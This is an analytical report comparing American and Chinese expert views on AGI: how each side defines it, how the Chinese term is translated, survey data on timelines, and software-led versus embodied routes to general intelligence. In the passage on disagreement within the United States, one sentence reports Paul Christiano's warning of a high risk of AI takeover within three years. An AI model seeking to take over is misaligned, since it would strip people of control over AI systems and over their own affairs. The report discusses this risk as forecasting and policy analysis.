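# Why American and Chinese experts expect different things of AGI, and what this means for talks between the two governments

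## What does AGI mean in each country, and who are the experts?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. People disagree about its exact definition and when it will arrive. The heads of the leading American AI companies mostly expect it within a few years. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, called it "a near-term thing" in February 2026, as Johanna Costigan recalls in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of short expert essays on Chinese technology policy. In October Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, cut his estimate to two to three years, *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports.

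Many prominent Chinese experts talk about AGI differently. Zhang Peng is chief executive of Zhipu (Z.ai), one of the strongest Chinese AI companies. In September 2025, a week after Altman predicted that AI beyond the human level could exist by the end of the decade, Zhang said the idea was too vague to put a date on. He thought AI might beat people in one or a few respects by 2030 and still fall "far short in many areas", according to Free Malaysia Today's *China’s Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030* (2025). Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, holds that getting AI into everyone's hands matters more to China than pursuing AGI, according to Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026).

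A government that expects machines to equal people by 2029 will probably want different things from talks about AI than a government that sees AI mainly as a new industrial tool. But the contrast between the two countries is easy to exaggerate, because views also differ within each. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* reports that Wu Yongming, chief executive of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, called AGI a certainty in September 2025 and named superintelligence as the ultimate goal. The American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes that anyone has basically solved AGI, according to the online reference work Longterm Wiki.

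### The vocabulary of the debate

In this debate, a timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive. Superintelligence means AI well beyond human ability in nearly every field. Since 2026 the Trump administration has also used "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so an American official who uses the term may not mean superhuman AI.

Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon rest largely on the record of large language models, AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text, and often images and sound, by predicting what comes next. Developers have improved them largely by scaling, which means using more computing power, data and training. American export controls limit China's access to compute, the computing power available to train and run models, by restricting sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them.

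Many people at the American laboratories also expect a push from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, calls this the laboratories' dominant working theory of how AGI gets built. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a loop in which a model that is good enough at coding and research helps to produce the next model, which then does the same job faster. Altman has set 2028 as the target for an AI that can build its own successor without people.

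People who accept this theory have a reason to predict an early date for AGI even while much work remains, because they expect the last stretch to go fastest. People who think general intelligence also requires a body and experience of the physical world (the idea behind embodied AI, which usually means robots) have less reason to predict an early date, because robots have to be built and can learn only as fast as physical events happen.

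Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments. In Track 2 talks, experts and former officials meet unofficially and cannot make commitments for their governments. Track 1.5 talks mix the two, usually with serving officials attending in a private capacity.

### Why a date needs a definition

Suppose two engineers agree on every technical forecast. Both expect software that can do most office work in 2028, a system that makes first-rate discoveries in physics in 2032, and a robot that can run an unfamiliar household in 2040. Asked for the year of AGI, one thinks of office work and answers 2028. The other answers 2040, because they think a system that can't handle housework isn't general. Their survey answers would be twelve years apart only because they define AGI differently.

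Something similar happened in the autumn of 2026. On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Seven weeks later, Hassabis still placed AGI two to three years away. By AGI, Hassabis means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. He has proposed an "Einstein Test" for recognising one and hopes to use such a system to study fundamental physics. The two may also disagree about what current models can do, so definitions explain less here than in the engineers' case, but much of the gap between "now" and "2028 or 2029" probably comes from how demanding a definition each of them uses.

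There is less doubt about what the models can do than about what to call it. The strongest ones available in December 2026 act as agents, which carry out long tasks inside ordinary software, and they can do at least what Astra did at its launch. OpenAI showed Astra formatting a legal contract and building a 3D game, and reported that it could lay out a printed circuit board and draft a tax return. Fried adds that Astra helped improve a mathematical result on gaps between prime numbers, and that OpenAI rated it as potentially able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human guidance. Someone who judges AGI by office work may well think these abilities qualify, but someone who judges it by physical work in a kitchen will not.

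### One Chinese term, two readings

Translation adds to the doubt about what AGI means. The standard Chinese term is 通用人工智能 (*tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng*). The first two characters mean "general" or "general-purpose", and the last four mean "artificial intelligence". A translator can therefore reasonably choose either "artificial general intelligence", which suggests a machine with a mind as broad as a person's, or "general-purpose AI", which suggests a tool with many uses.

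William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese AI at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, think both countries are talking about the same end goal. In an interview with Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat*, they said that Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who spent years in China, popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s, and that his colleague Pei Wang proposed 通用人工智能 (literally "general artificial intelligence") for the same concept. Goertzel later admitted that he preferred Wang's word order, but he kept "AGI" because he feared people would misconstrue "GAI". Hannas and Chang say their team has read thousands of Chinese documents on AI and finds that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

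Hannas, Chang and colleagues had earlier read the term more loosely in *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022). Drawing on hundreds of Chinese documents, they concluded that it referred to a search for more broadly capable AI, which might turn out less able than people, comparable to them or superior. They argued from word order. The English phrase describes an artificial form of "general intelligence", and the only familiar model of that is human. Because "general" modifies "artificial intelligence" as a whole in Chinese, the phrase doesn't imply a comparison with people. A transposed form that copies the English order, 人工通用智能, exists, but the team found it far less common.

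The later view fits current usage better, at least outside government. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), an article on Hassabis's new forecast from the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), uses 通用人工智能 for AGI in its headline without explanation, then gives Hassabis's definition in terms of the human mind. Readers can hardly miss what the term means there. State planning documents are harder to interpret because their drafters rarely define their terms.

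Two such documents matter most. The first is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. The plan, which English readers know from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), contains the phrase 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, roughly "data-driven mathematical models and theory of general artificial intelligence". In one article, the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, treats this phrase as the beginning of a Chinese AGI goal but also says that national policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term by name. Qian thinks the 2017 wording can safely be read as general-purpose AI, which seems the more natural reading. The phrase names a topic in mathematical theory, and in 2017 nearly every working AI system did one narrow job, so a system that could do several would already have counted as general.

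The other document is the 15th Five-Year Plan, which the government published in March 2026 to guide policy until 2030. One sentence encourages innovation in multimodal AI (systems that handle images and sound as well as text), AI agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, and ends with the clause 探索通用人工智能发展路径 ("explore development paths for 通用人工智能"). The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* quotes the Chinese text and points out that AGI gets less than half a sentence in the 140-page document.

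Specialists translate that half-sentence both ways. Costigan, in the DigiChina collection, renders the goal as "general-purpose AI" and argues that "general" describes the tool's uses, whereas American definitions focus on human-like intelligence. Paul Triolo, in the same collection, takes the clause to mean AGI. So does the consultancy Trivium China, whose *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, which is true only if the 2017 phrase did not mean AGI.

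The best evidence for reading 通用人工智能 as AGI is the plan's next sentence, which promotes 通用大模型, general-purpose large models, alongside models for particular industries. Qian observes that the drafters treat general-purpose models and 通用人工智能 as separate tracks. General-purpose models also already exist, and officials would be unlikely to ask researchers to explore paths towards something they then describe as a product to develop and deploy. In 2023 the Beijing city government used almost the same words to call for "new paths" to 通用人工智能, and tied them to embodied and brain-inspired systems, which are research programmes that aim for more than versatile office software.

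The 2026 clause probably means AGI in some sense of the term. But it sets no level of ability and no date, so a reader who takes it to mean what Altman means by AGI is adding both.

### Three working definitions

American laboratories tend to define AGI by the economic work software can do or the human cognitive abilities it has. OpenAI's definition, as quoted by Longterm Wiki, is "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Hassabis sets a higher bar, requiring all the cognitive abilities of the mind. Amodei dislikes the term and forecasts an equivalent under other names. Even within OpenAI, the definition has loosened. The company's agreement with Microsoft once attached contractual consequences to reaching AGI, but no longer does. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes Brockman calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept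 or spiritual concept" at the Astra briefing. Siegler, a technology columnist, concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

The most recent account of how Chinese laboratories define AGI comes from Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, he writes that the laboratories define AGI instrumentally, as AI "smart enough to do human work" rather than a conscious or godlike system, and see it as one long-term goal among several. This is one visitor's summary of many conversations, and the laboratories' views may vary more than it suggests. The newsletter Geopolitechs, whose author regularly takes part in expert dialogues between China, America and Europe, reports in *What is AGI* that Chinese companies often have no single definition even internally, and that their public remarks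 on AGI often reflect one person's opinion.

The Chinese definition of AGI is very similar to OpenAI's because both measure AGI by work. If anything, the Chinese bar is lower, since a system that can do human work need not outperform humans. On that definition alone, a Chinese laboratory head should name an earlier year than Altman does. When Chinese laboratory heads give later dates, or decline to give any, the reason must be what they expect the technology to do, what they count as "human work" (which may include factory work), or what they find it useful to say. Graylin sees the difference as one of framing, with AGI treated either as one goal among several or as a single technological end point, and suspects that this feeds misperceptions on both sides.

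Zhu Song-Chun offers a different kind of definition. Zhu taught for many years at American universities and now directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory founded in 2020 with 通用人工智能 in its Chinese name. He describes AGI as an agent that grows by learning, in stages, within a "mathematical space". His example is Tong Tong, a simulated child. Zhu told the Chinese broadcaster CGTN, in an interview that Geopolitechs transcribed in March 2026, how her world had expanded. She began in a small room with toys on a desktop, where she learned to pick them up and stack them. Her makers then gave her a larger room to move about in, then an apartment with a washing machine, parents, grandparents and a younger brother. Later she went to kindergarten, and she now lives in a simulated town, where she has to find things out by asking around. Qian notes that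 Zhu counts emotions among the true marks of human intelligence, and that the institute wants its agents to form their own values from human examples.

This definition specifies what kind of thing AGI is, not how well it must perform. Zhu calls Tong Tong "really the first AGI agent", though Astra would presumably do far better at tax law. Since he says the first example already exists, he shouldn't be grouped with those who think AGI is far away. He rejects the American companies' idea of what they are building. He says most company people who talk about AGI have done no deep research on it and use the word to raise money, which is nearly the same as Siegler's complaint.

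### Laboratory heads, scientists, advisers and officials

Four groups in each country make public statements about AGI, and they have different reasons to speak. The heads of laboratories know the most about unreleased models and have the largest commercial interest in AGI. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis are in this group, as are Zhang Peng, Wu Yongming and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who has said publicly that he wants to build AGI. Qian concedes that sceptics may attribute some of Zhang's remarks about AGI to commercial motives, since he made them just before Zhipu went public.

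Academic scientists have less commercial interest in predicting that AGI will arrive soon, though they often have a research programme to defend. Marcus is an American example. In China the most eminent include Zhu and two scientists at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Zhang Bo. Yao won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Zhang pioneered embodied AI in China in the 1980s.

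Policy advisers put the science into terms that governments can use. Chinese advisers include Gong Ke and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who is among the most influential. Dean Ball, an American adviser, helped draft the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan. That December, he said on a podcast that he was relieved China did not yet seem "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is close and will change everything.

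Chinese officials, who speak for the state, say very little about AGI. Costigan notes in the DigiChina collection that the government's 2026 work report, which sets the year's priorities, leaves out AGI.

In China especially, one person may belong to two groups. Tang Jie, who convened a meeting of leading Chinese AI figures in January 2026, is both chief scientist at Zhipu and a professor at Tsinghua, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Zhipu began as an offshoot of Tsinghua. Zheng Nanning, a professor in Xi'an, briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, on AI in April 2025 at a session chaired by Xi Jinping. Listeners therefore have to work out whether a remark by Tang or Zheng is science, business or advice to the state.

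Comparing experts from different groups can also exaggerate the gap between the two countries. Commentators often compare the head of an American laboratory with a Chinese academic or adviser, such as Altman with Gong Ke. Part of the difference between those two comes from their roles, since Altman sells AI and Gong advises on how to spread it. Altman's views are much closer to those of Wu Yongming, who also sells AI.

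Participation in the talks is also uneven. Officials conduct Track 1 talks, while the Chinese participants in unofficial dialogues are usually academic scientists and policy advisers. Xue Lan and several Chinese scientists, for example, attended the International Dialogue on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, where they met prominent Western scientists and drafted a joint statement on red lines for AI, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. People from the companies do appear, particularly around the Shanghai conference, but the American participants often hear about Chinese laboratories from people who do not run them. Geopolitechs describes the result: American participants debate and model the arrival of AGI almost daily, Chinese official statements barely mention it, and some of the Americans wonder whether Beijing is hiding a Manhattan Project.

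## How large is the gap, and do surveys confirm it?

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey from the spring of 2016 in which machine-learning researchers with first degrees from China expected machines to outperform people at every task within about 28 years, while those with first degrees from the United States expected it to take 76. These figures conflict with the assumption that Chinese experts have always been the more cautious ones. The survey predates ChatGPT by six years, and its respondents have little in common with the people who speak for either country on AGI today. Later surveys of the same kind found the same regional pattern, but the best-known public statements of 2025 and 2026 suggest the opposite.

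### The 2016 survey

Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) replied. Most answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", which the team defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition is stricter than OpenAI's definition of AGI, which covers most economically valuable work rather than every task.

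Each respondent gave three estimates, for example the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such machines. The team turned each person's answers into a curve of probability over time, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average passed 50%. That year was 2061 for the whole sample, 45 years away. The wait was 30 years for people with Asian first degrees and 74 years for those with North American ones. Region predicted a person's answer, but seniority and citations did not. The team's regression, which allows for seniority and citations, implies that the North Americans expected to wait nearly three times as long as the Asians.

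The team also asked some respondents about particular jobs. The table shows how many years from 2016 each group thought it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do each job better and more cheaply than people.

| What machines could do | North American first degree | Asian first degree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver's job | 10.6 | 10.2 | 0.4 |
| Retail salesperson's job | 20.2 | 10.0 | 10.2 |
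| Surgeon's job | 41.0 | 31.4 | 9.6 |
| AI researcher's job | 123.6 | 109.0 | 14.6 |
| Every task | 74 | 30 | 44 |
| Every occupation | 168.6 | 104.2 | 64.4 |

The two groups agreed almost exactly about truck drivers and differed most on the broadest questions, where nobody had much evidence. Answers were inconsistent even within one region. People with Asian degrees put the automation of every task 30 years away and the automation of every occupation 104 years away, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. Changing the wording moved their answer by 74 years, far more than the 44 years that separated them from the North Americans. The answers therefore show a regional pattern, but its size in years means rather little.

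Grace and colleagues classed respondents as "Asian" by where they took their first degree, as a stand-in for country of origin, and they note that many of these respondents had since moved abroad. Someone with a first degree from Tsinghua who worked at a laboratory in California would count as Chinese. The survey therefore compared people trained in the two countries, many of whom may have been colleagues, and cannot show what researchers working in China thought.

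### Did the pattern last?

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey, run in late 2019 with authors from the 2018 conferences. Of the 2,652 people contacted, 296 provided usable sets of forecasts. The threshold was lower, since machines only had to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, yet the overall forecast was still 2060. People with Asian first degrees again expected a shorter wait than people with North American ones. Zhang and colleagues put the difference at 49%, but their regression uses a logarithmic scale, and the coefficients convert to a little under 40%. The 2019 result is weak on its own, because some variables will look important by chance when many are tested, and Zhang and colleagues warn that none of their significant results would survive a standard correction for this.

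The next two surveys were larger, with 738 respondents in the summer of 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. Both used the 2016 definition of high-level machine intelligence again. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the year by which respondents saw an even chance of it fell from 2060 to 2047 between the two surveys. They also found that in 2016, 2022 and 2023, people with Asian first degrees expected it significantly sooner than those with North American ones. In 2023 the Asian group expected it 11 years earlier than everyone else combined.

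The 44-year gap in 2016 and the 11-year gap in 2023 aren't directly comparable. The 2016 figure compares Asia with North America alone, while the 2023 figure also counts Europeans, whose 2016 forecasts fell between the two. Everyone's forecasts had also moved earlier by 2023, which leaves less room for a gap. The Asian group is defined by Asian degrees, so it includes graduates of Indian, Japanese and Korean universities, and the 11-year gap can't be used as a figure for China.

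In the same survey, researchers with Asian first degrees gave a median chance of 10% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, compared with 5% for those with European or North American first degrees. At least in this sample, that contradicts the common assumption that Asian experts are less worried about AI.

### A survey inside China

The conference surveys reach people who publish at international venues, whereas Zeng and Sun's *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* surveyed people in China. Zeng Yi is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who works on brain-inspired AI and AI ethics, and Kang Sun is a researcher at the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, which Zeng founded. Between May and July 2021, they posted an anonymous 13-question survey online, where anyone who saw the link could answer. They also shared it on the messaging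 service WeChat and invited distinguished scientists through four professional bodies. Of the 1,032 valid responses, about 14% came from AI scholars and 15% from people developing AI technology, so fewer than a third of respondents worked in AI. Another 27% came from other natural sciences, 5% from the humanities and social sciences, and 38% from other professions.

Zeng and Sun used "strong AI" to mean AI that at least matches people in every respect. More than 76% of the AI scholars and developers thought it could be achieved, and people in other fields hardly differed. Of all respondents, 77% thought it should be developed. Support was lowest among scholars in the humanities and social sciences, at 64%. Yet 68% of all respondents also thought that strong AI would threaten human existence. If the same people answered both questions, at least 45% of them thought strong AI should be developed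 even though they considered it an existential risk. The respondents explained this partly by the benefits they expected, above all higher productivity. Their most common fears were about AI that people could not control.

The survey also reports separately on 63 respondents who held fellowships or similar honours in AI, computing or automation. They were slightly more enthusiastic and more worried about strong AI than the other respondents. About 81% thought strong AI possible, 79% thought it should be developed and 72% saw an existential risk. They did not expect strong AI soon. Asked which animal's level autonomous AI could reach by 2030, 21% chose the fruit fly, 16% chose the rat and three people chose humans.

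The most popular date for strong AI in the whole sample was 2050, followed by "after 2120". Zeng and Sun conclude that Chinese respondents expected strong AI somewhat later than experts abroad, but their comparison doesn't support this. They compare the 89% of respondents who picked any date, including the open-ended "after 2120", with a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh in which the 90% mark for AI scholars fell around 2109. The 89% is only the share of respondents who thought strong AI would ever arrive, so it doesn't correspond to a date.

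A rough alternative is to compare the most popular Chinese answer, 2050, with the dates international researchers gave at about the same time, which were 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The Chinese figure is the most popular answer and the international figures are midpoints of an averaged curve, so the comparison can't rule out a small difference. But it gives no sign that the Chinese respondents expected a much later date, and enough of them chose "after 2120" to show that opinion within China varied widely.

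### What prominent people have said since 2025

Public statements from 2025 and 2026 give a very different impression. Altman expected AI to surpass the human level by the end of the decade, Hassabis expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, and Brockman thinks OpenAI has already achieved it. Amodei's loop, in which models help to build their successors, also implies a short wait. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for RAND, an American research organisation, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models drafted and the human researchers checked. In early 2026, they noted that some credible forecasters, including leaders of frontier laboratories, expected AGI within one to four years.

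Chinese public figures rarely name a year. The clearest exception is Robin Li, chief executive of the search and AI company Baidu, who predicted that AGI would not arrive before 2034. Awesome Capital's *China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026), a blog's copy of a news story from June, contrasts this with Elon Musk's forecast at the time of 2026. That year is almost over, and whether Musk was right depends on how one defines AGI. Zhang Peng of Zhipu would not give a date for superintelligence.

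Academics and advisers are even vaguer. Lu Chuanying, a scholar of international relations at Tongji University in Shanghai, complained in May 2026 that AGI timelines "are generally overly optimistic". *China-US AGI Development Should Not Be Framed as a Simple Binary Opposition* (Lu, 2026) also objects that industry and technical communities have defined AGI without an academic consensus. Lu gives no date or definition, so readers can't tell whether 2035 would also be too optimistic. Gong Ke's preference for spreading AI over pursuing AGI is about priorities, and someone could hold it whether they expected AGI in 2030 or never.

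This makes the public gap hard to measure. Li's date is at least five or six years later than Hassabis's, but Li's forecast is older and Li may have had a different kind of system in mind. Li's date is also late compared with those of the American laboratory heads, but it is not unusual compared with most other forecasts, including Western ones. According to Sarma and colleagues, the central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on trends in computing power were in the 2030s as of early 2026.

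The rest of the difference is in how willing people are to give dates. If an American laboratory head says "two to three years" and a Chinese adviser says the timelines are too optimistic, they disagree, but nobody can say by how many years.

### How much do people disagree within each country?

Opinion in the United States ranges so widely that it includes nearly everything Chinese experts have said. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). An AI able to take over would presumably meet most definitions of AGI, so his warning implies a short timeline, though he did not give a date for AGI.

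Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) in the same month. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They think how fast AI affects society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They also see a growing difference between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. A Chinese adviser who wants to put AI to work in factories could agree with most of this. Gary Marcus is more sceptical than many of the Chinese scientists whom Americans describe as sceptics.

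The heads of the laboratories are not typical American experts either. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American group, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI specialists, skilled amateur forecasters and members of the public about the future of AI. Gizmodo summed up the panel's first results, published in November 2025, by saying that most of the AI leaders "with the loudest microphones" call superintelligence imminent, while the panel's experts expect much slower progress. Sarma and colleagues say that differences in training or information don't explain the disagreement, since people in the same organisation who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

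Chinese opinion is divided too. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024), an anonymous contributor's account for ChinaTalk, translates a public discussion in Beijing in March 2024 at which two speakers disagreed about how far existing methods would go. Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, said that people who expect scaling to hit its limits soon are not real practitioners. Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, thought large models were an important way towards AGI but suspected that they might never reproduce some aspects of human intelligence. Zhang sounded closer to Altman than to Li on this question, though neither speaker gave a date for AGI.

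There are newer signs of division. According to Awesome Capital, the chief AI scientist of the Chinese technology group Tencent is a former OpenAI researcher who wants to build AGI. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution in Washington, writes in High Capacity's *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) that Chinese technology leaders and researchers talk openly about AGI, while policymakers seem uninterested in a race to reach it. Chan finds this puzzling because the American and Chinese governments see the stakes in quantum technology, fusion and space in much the same way. In another piece for High Capacity, Chan writes that Chinese companies talk less about AGI as a turning point in human history, and names Alibaba's Wu Yongming and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng as exceptions. The two observations are compatible, because a company can want to build AGI and mention it often without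 expecting it to be such a turning point.

### How can both findings be true?

The surveys and the public statements come from different groups of people, which explains much of the contradiction between them. The conference surveys sampled working researchers, most of them academics, and sorted them by where they had studied. The public statements come from a few dozen executives, eminent professors and advisers. Machine-learning researchers with Chinese degrees can expect AGI sooner than those with American degrees even if the advisers whom foreigners meet in Beijing expect it later than Altman does. These advisers are older than the typical conference author, but the surveys don't suggest that age explains the difference. Grace and colleagues found no effect of seniority on forecasts in 2016, and time in the field made no significant difference in 2023.

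The gap between the laboratory heads and the rest of their profession is also larger than the gap between regions. In October 2023, the surveyed researchers gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. Hassabis now says 2028 or 2029. The difference is almost 20 years, compared with 11 between researchers with Asian degrees and everyone else. Some of it reflects three years of progress since the survey, and some reflects the survey's definition, which requires machines to do every task more cheaply than people. But comparing Altman and Hassabis, as representatives of American experts, with Lu and Gong, as representatives of Chinese ones, partly measures the difference between people who run laboratories and people who don't.

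Expert opinion has also moved quickly. Grace and colleagues found that the average forecast came forward by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after moving by only one year in the previous six. A regional comparison from 2016 or 2021 is therefore weak evidence of what experts think in 2026. American views may have shifted further than Chinese ones since ChatGPT appeared, which would explain why the old surveys don't match the new statements. This guess is plausible, but no survey has tested it.

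The form of the question also affects forecasts. In each of their surveys, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. They gave others fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead, and asked how likely it was to exist by then. The two forms should yield the same forecast, but in 2023 the first group put the 50% point 17 years away and the second group put it 34 years away. The team assigned the two forms at random, so this effect can't have produced the regional difference within the survey. But the effect is larger than that difference, so it is risky to compare answers to questions that differ in form.

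Most public remarks are not answers to a standard question. An interviewer who asks an American executive when AGI will arrive is asking for a year, and survey respondents give earlier dates when asked this way. Zhang Peng's remark, made a week after Altman had proposed the end of the decade, was about what AI would be able to do by 2030, which resembles the form of question that gets later forecasts. The effect of wording on any one person can't be measured, and it would be unreasonable to attribute Zhang's scepticism to it alone. But when one side proposes dates and the other reacts to them, some of the apparent gap may come from the order in which they speak.

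None of these surveys shows which group is right. AI researchers have a mixed record as forecasters. The 2016 respondents gave AI an even chance of beating professional testers at a full set of Atari video games by late 2033, but in March 2020 DeepMind announced a system that passed the human benchmark. Yet Zhang and colleagues counted only two of the 2016 survey's milestones as achieved by January 2022, when the forecasts had implied about four, though the difference could be due to chance. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of such forecasts by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, argues that research skill and forecasting skill are different, since a specialist in one kind of algorithm may have little sense of where the whole field is heading. Its author therefore distrusts the exact dates and concludes from the 2023 survey only that a significant fraction of researchers saw AGI as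 a realistic near-term possibility.

### The missing survey

No survey since 2025 appears to have asked American and Chinese experts the same question about AGI timing and published the answers side by side. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI professionals, two-thirds of them academics, which found little consensus within or between professional groups about how soon to build AGI. That question concerns preferences, not forecasts, and the survey groups respondents by profession. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel did ask for AGI timelines in 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, but it compares experts with skilled forecasters and the public rather than Americans with Chinese.

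The most recent comparison of researchers by region dates from October 2023 and covers Asia as a whole, and the most recent separate figures for China and the United States date from 2016. Both contradict the usual story that Chinese experts are cautious, but both are too old to refute it. The evidence for that story in 2026 consists of remarks by prominent people. It is strongest for policy advisers, weaker for academic scientists, and weakest for the heads of Chinese AI companies, several of whom say they are trying to build AGI.

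## Do Chinese researchers hold a different theory of how general intelligence is reached?

Chinese and American experts may expect AGI at different times because they disagree about how to build it. Many prominent Chinese scientists think a machine needs a body and experience of the physical world to become generally intelligent. If they are right, American laboratories could automate all their programming and still not reach AGI. A Chinese scientist who holds this view could accept every published result about coding agents and see no reason to expect AGI sooner. This explanation is attractive because it doesn't require either side to be badly informed or insincere.

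Qian makes the fullest case that Chinese researchers hold a different theory of how general intelligence is reached. Qian compares the recursive self-improvement that American laboratories hope for with a slower loop that Chinese company founders, professors and heads of state-backed institutes describe.

### The software route

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, released in June 2026, describes the American route to general intelligence in stages. Scaling produced chatbots, and from 2023 engineers copied short pieces of code from them. Coding agents that could write and edit whole files followed in 2025. The agents of 2026 run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, which Anthropic says it has not reached, a model designs and trains its own successor.

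Coding matters so much because AI researchers do most of their work in code. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. It could also run well-defined experiments. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

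Claude was weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step, showed models the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude judge whose next step was better. The best model beat the researcher 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. Anthropic replies that most progress in AI comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and only rarely from brilliant ideas, so automating that work would speed up research even if people still chose its direction.

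The route implies short timelines partly because models are improving quickly. Anthropic measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and says the length of task that models can handle alone has been doubling about every four months. Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks in early 2026. If that pace held, models would handle tasks that take a person a working year, about 2,000 hours, in the second half of 2028. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, they would do so around the middle of 2030. The underlying measure requires only a 50% success rate, so even then models would not be reliable replacements for an employee.

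Feedback would bring the date closer still. To use invented numbers, if the next generation of models took 12 months to build and each generation halved the time needed for the one after, six generations would take just under two years instead of six years. If some step, such as a long training run, always took at least three months, they would take two and a half years. Anthropic accepts that the slowest step will set the overall pace, and reports that human code review had already become a bottleneck.

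### The embodied route

Qian quotes an interview in which Zhang Peng of Zhipu said, "First, you build a brain." Zhang would then give the brain hands and feet, let it act on the world, and use the results to improve it. Qian finds parts of this plan in many other Chinese statements and puts them in order.

The brain first needs several senses. Yan Junjie, chief executive of the AI company MiniMax, says that AGI must by nature handle images and sound as well as language. The brain also needs a world model, which predicts how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. To clear a table, a language model reasons in words about what to do, while a world model predicts that pulling the tablecloth will bring down the glasses. The Beijing Academy of AI, a state-backed laboratory, forecast that world models would become the main path to AGI in 2026.

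A robot body then lets the system act and test its predictions. Developers feed the results back as training data, and the retrained model tries again. Alibaba's Wu Yongming thinks the physical world is necessary because a fixed store of data, however large, contains only what people have already expressed. To go beyond that, he argues, AI has to collect its own experience.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua divides progress toward AGI into three stages: language models that interact with people, then agents that interact with the virtual world, and finally embodied AI that interacts with the physical world. He thinks most AI research has wrongly treated thinking as separate from the body and its environment. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also puts embodied interaction at the final stage. Andrew Yao calls embodied AI crucial if machines are to understand the physical world, but he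 expects it to remain built on large models.

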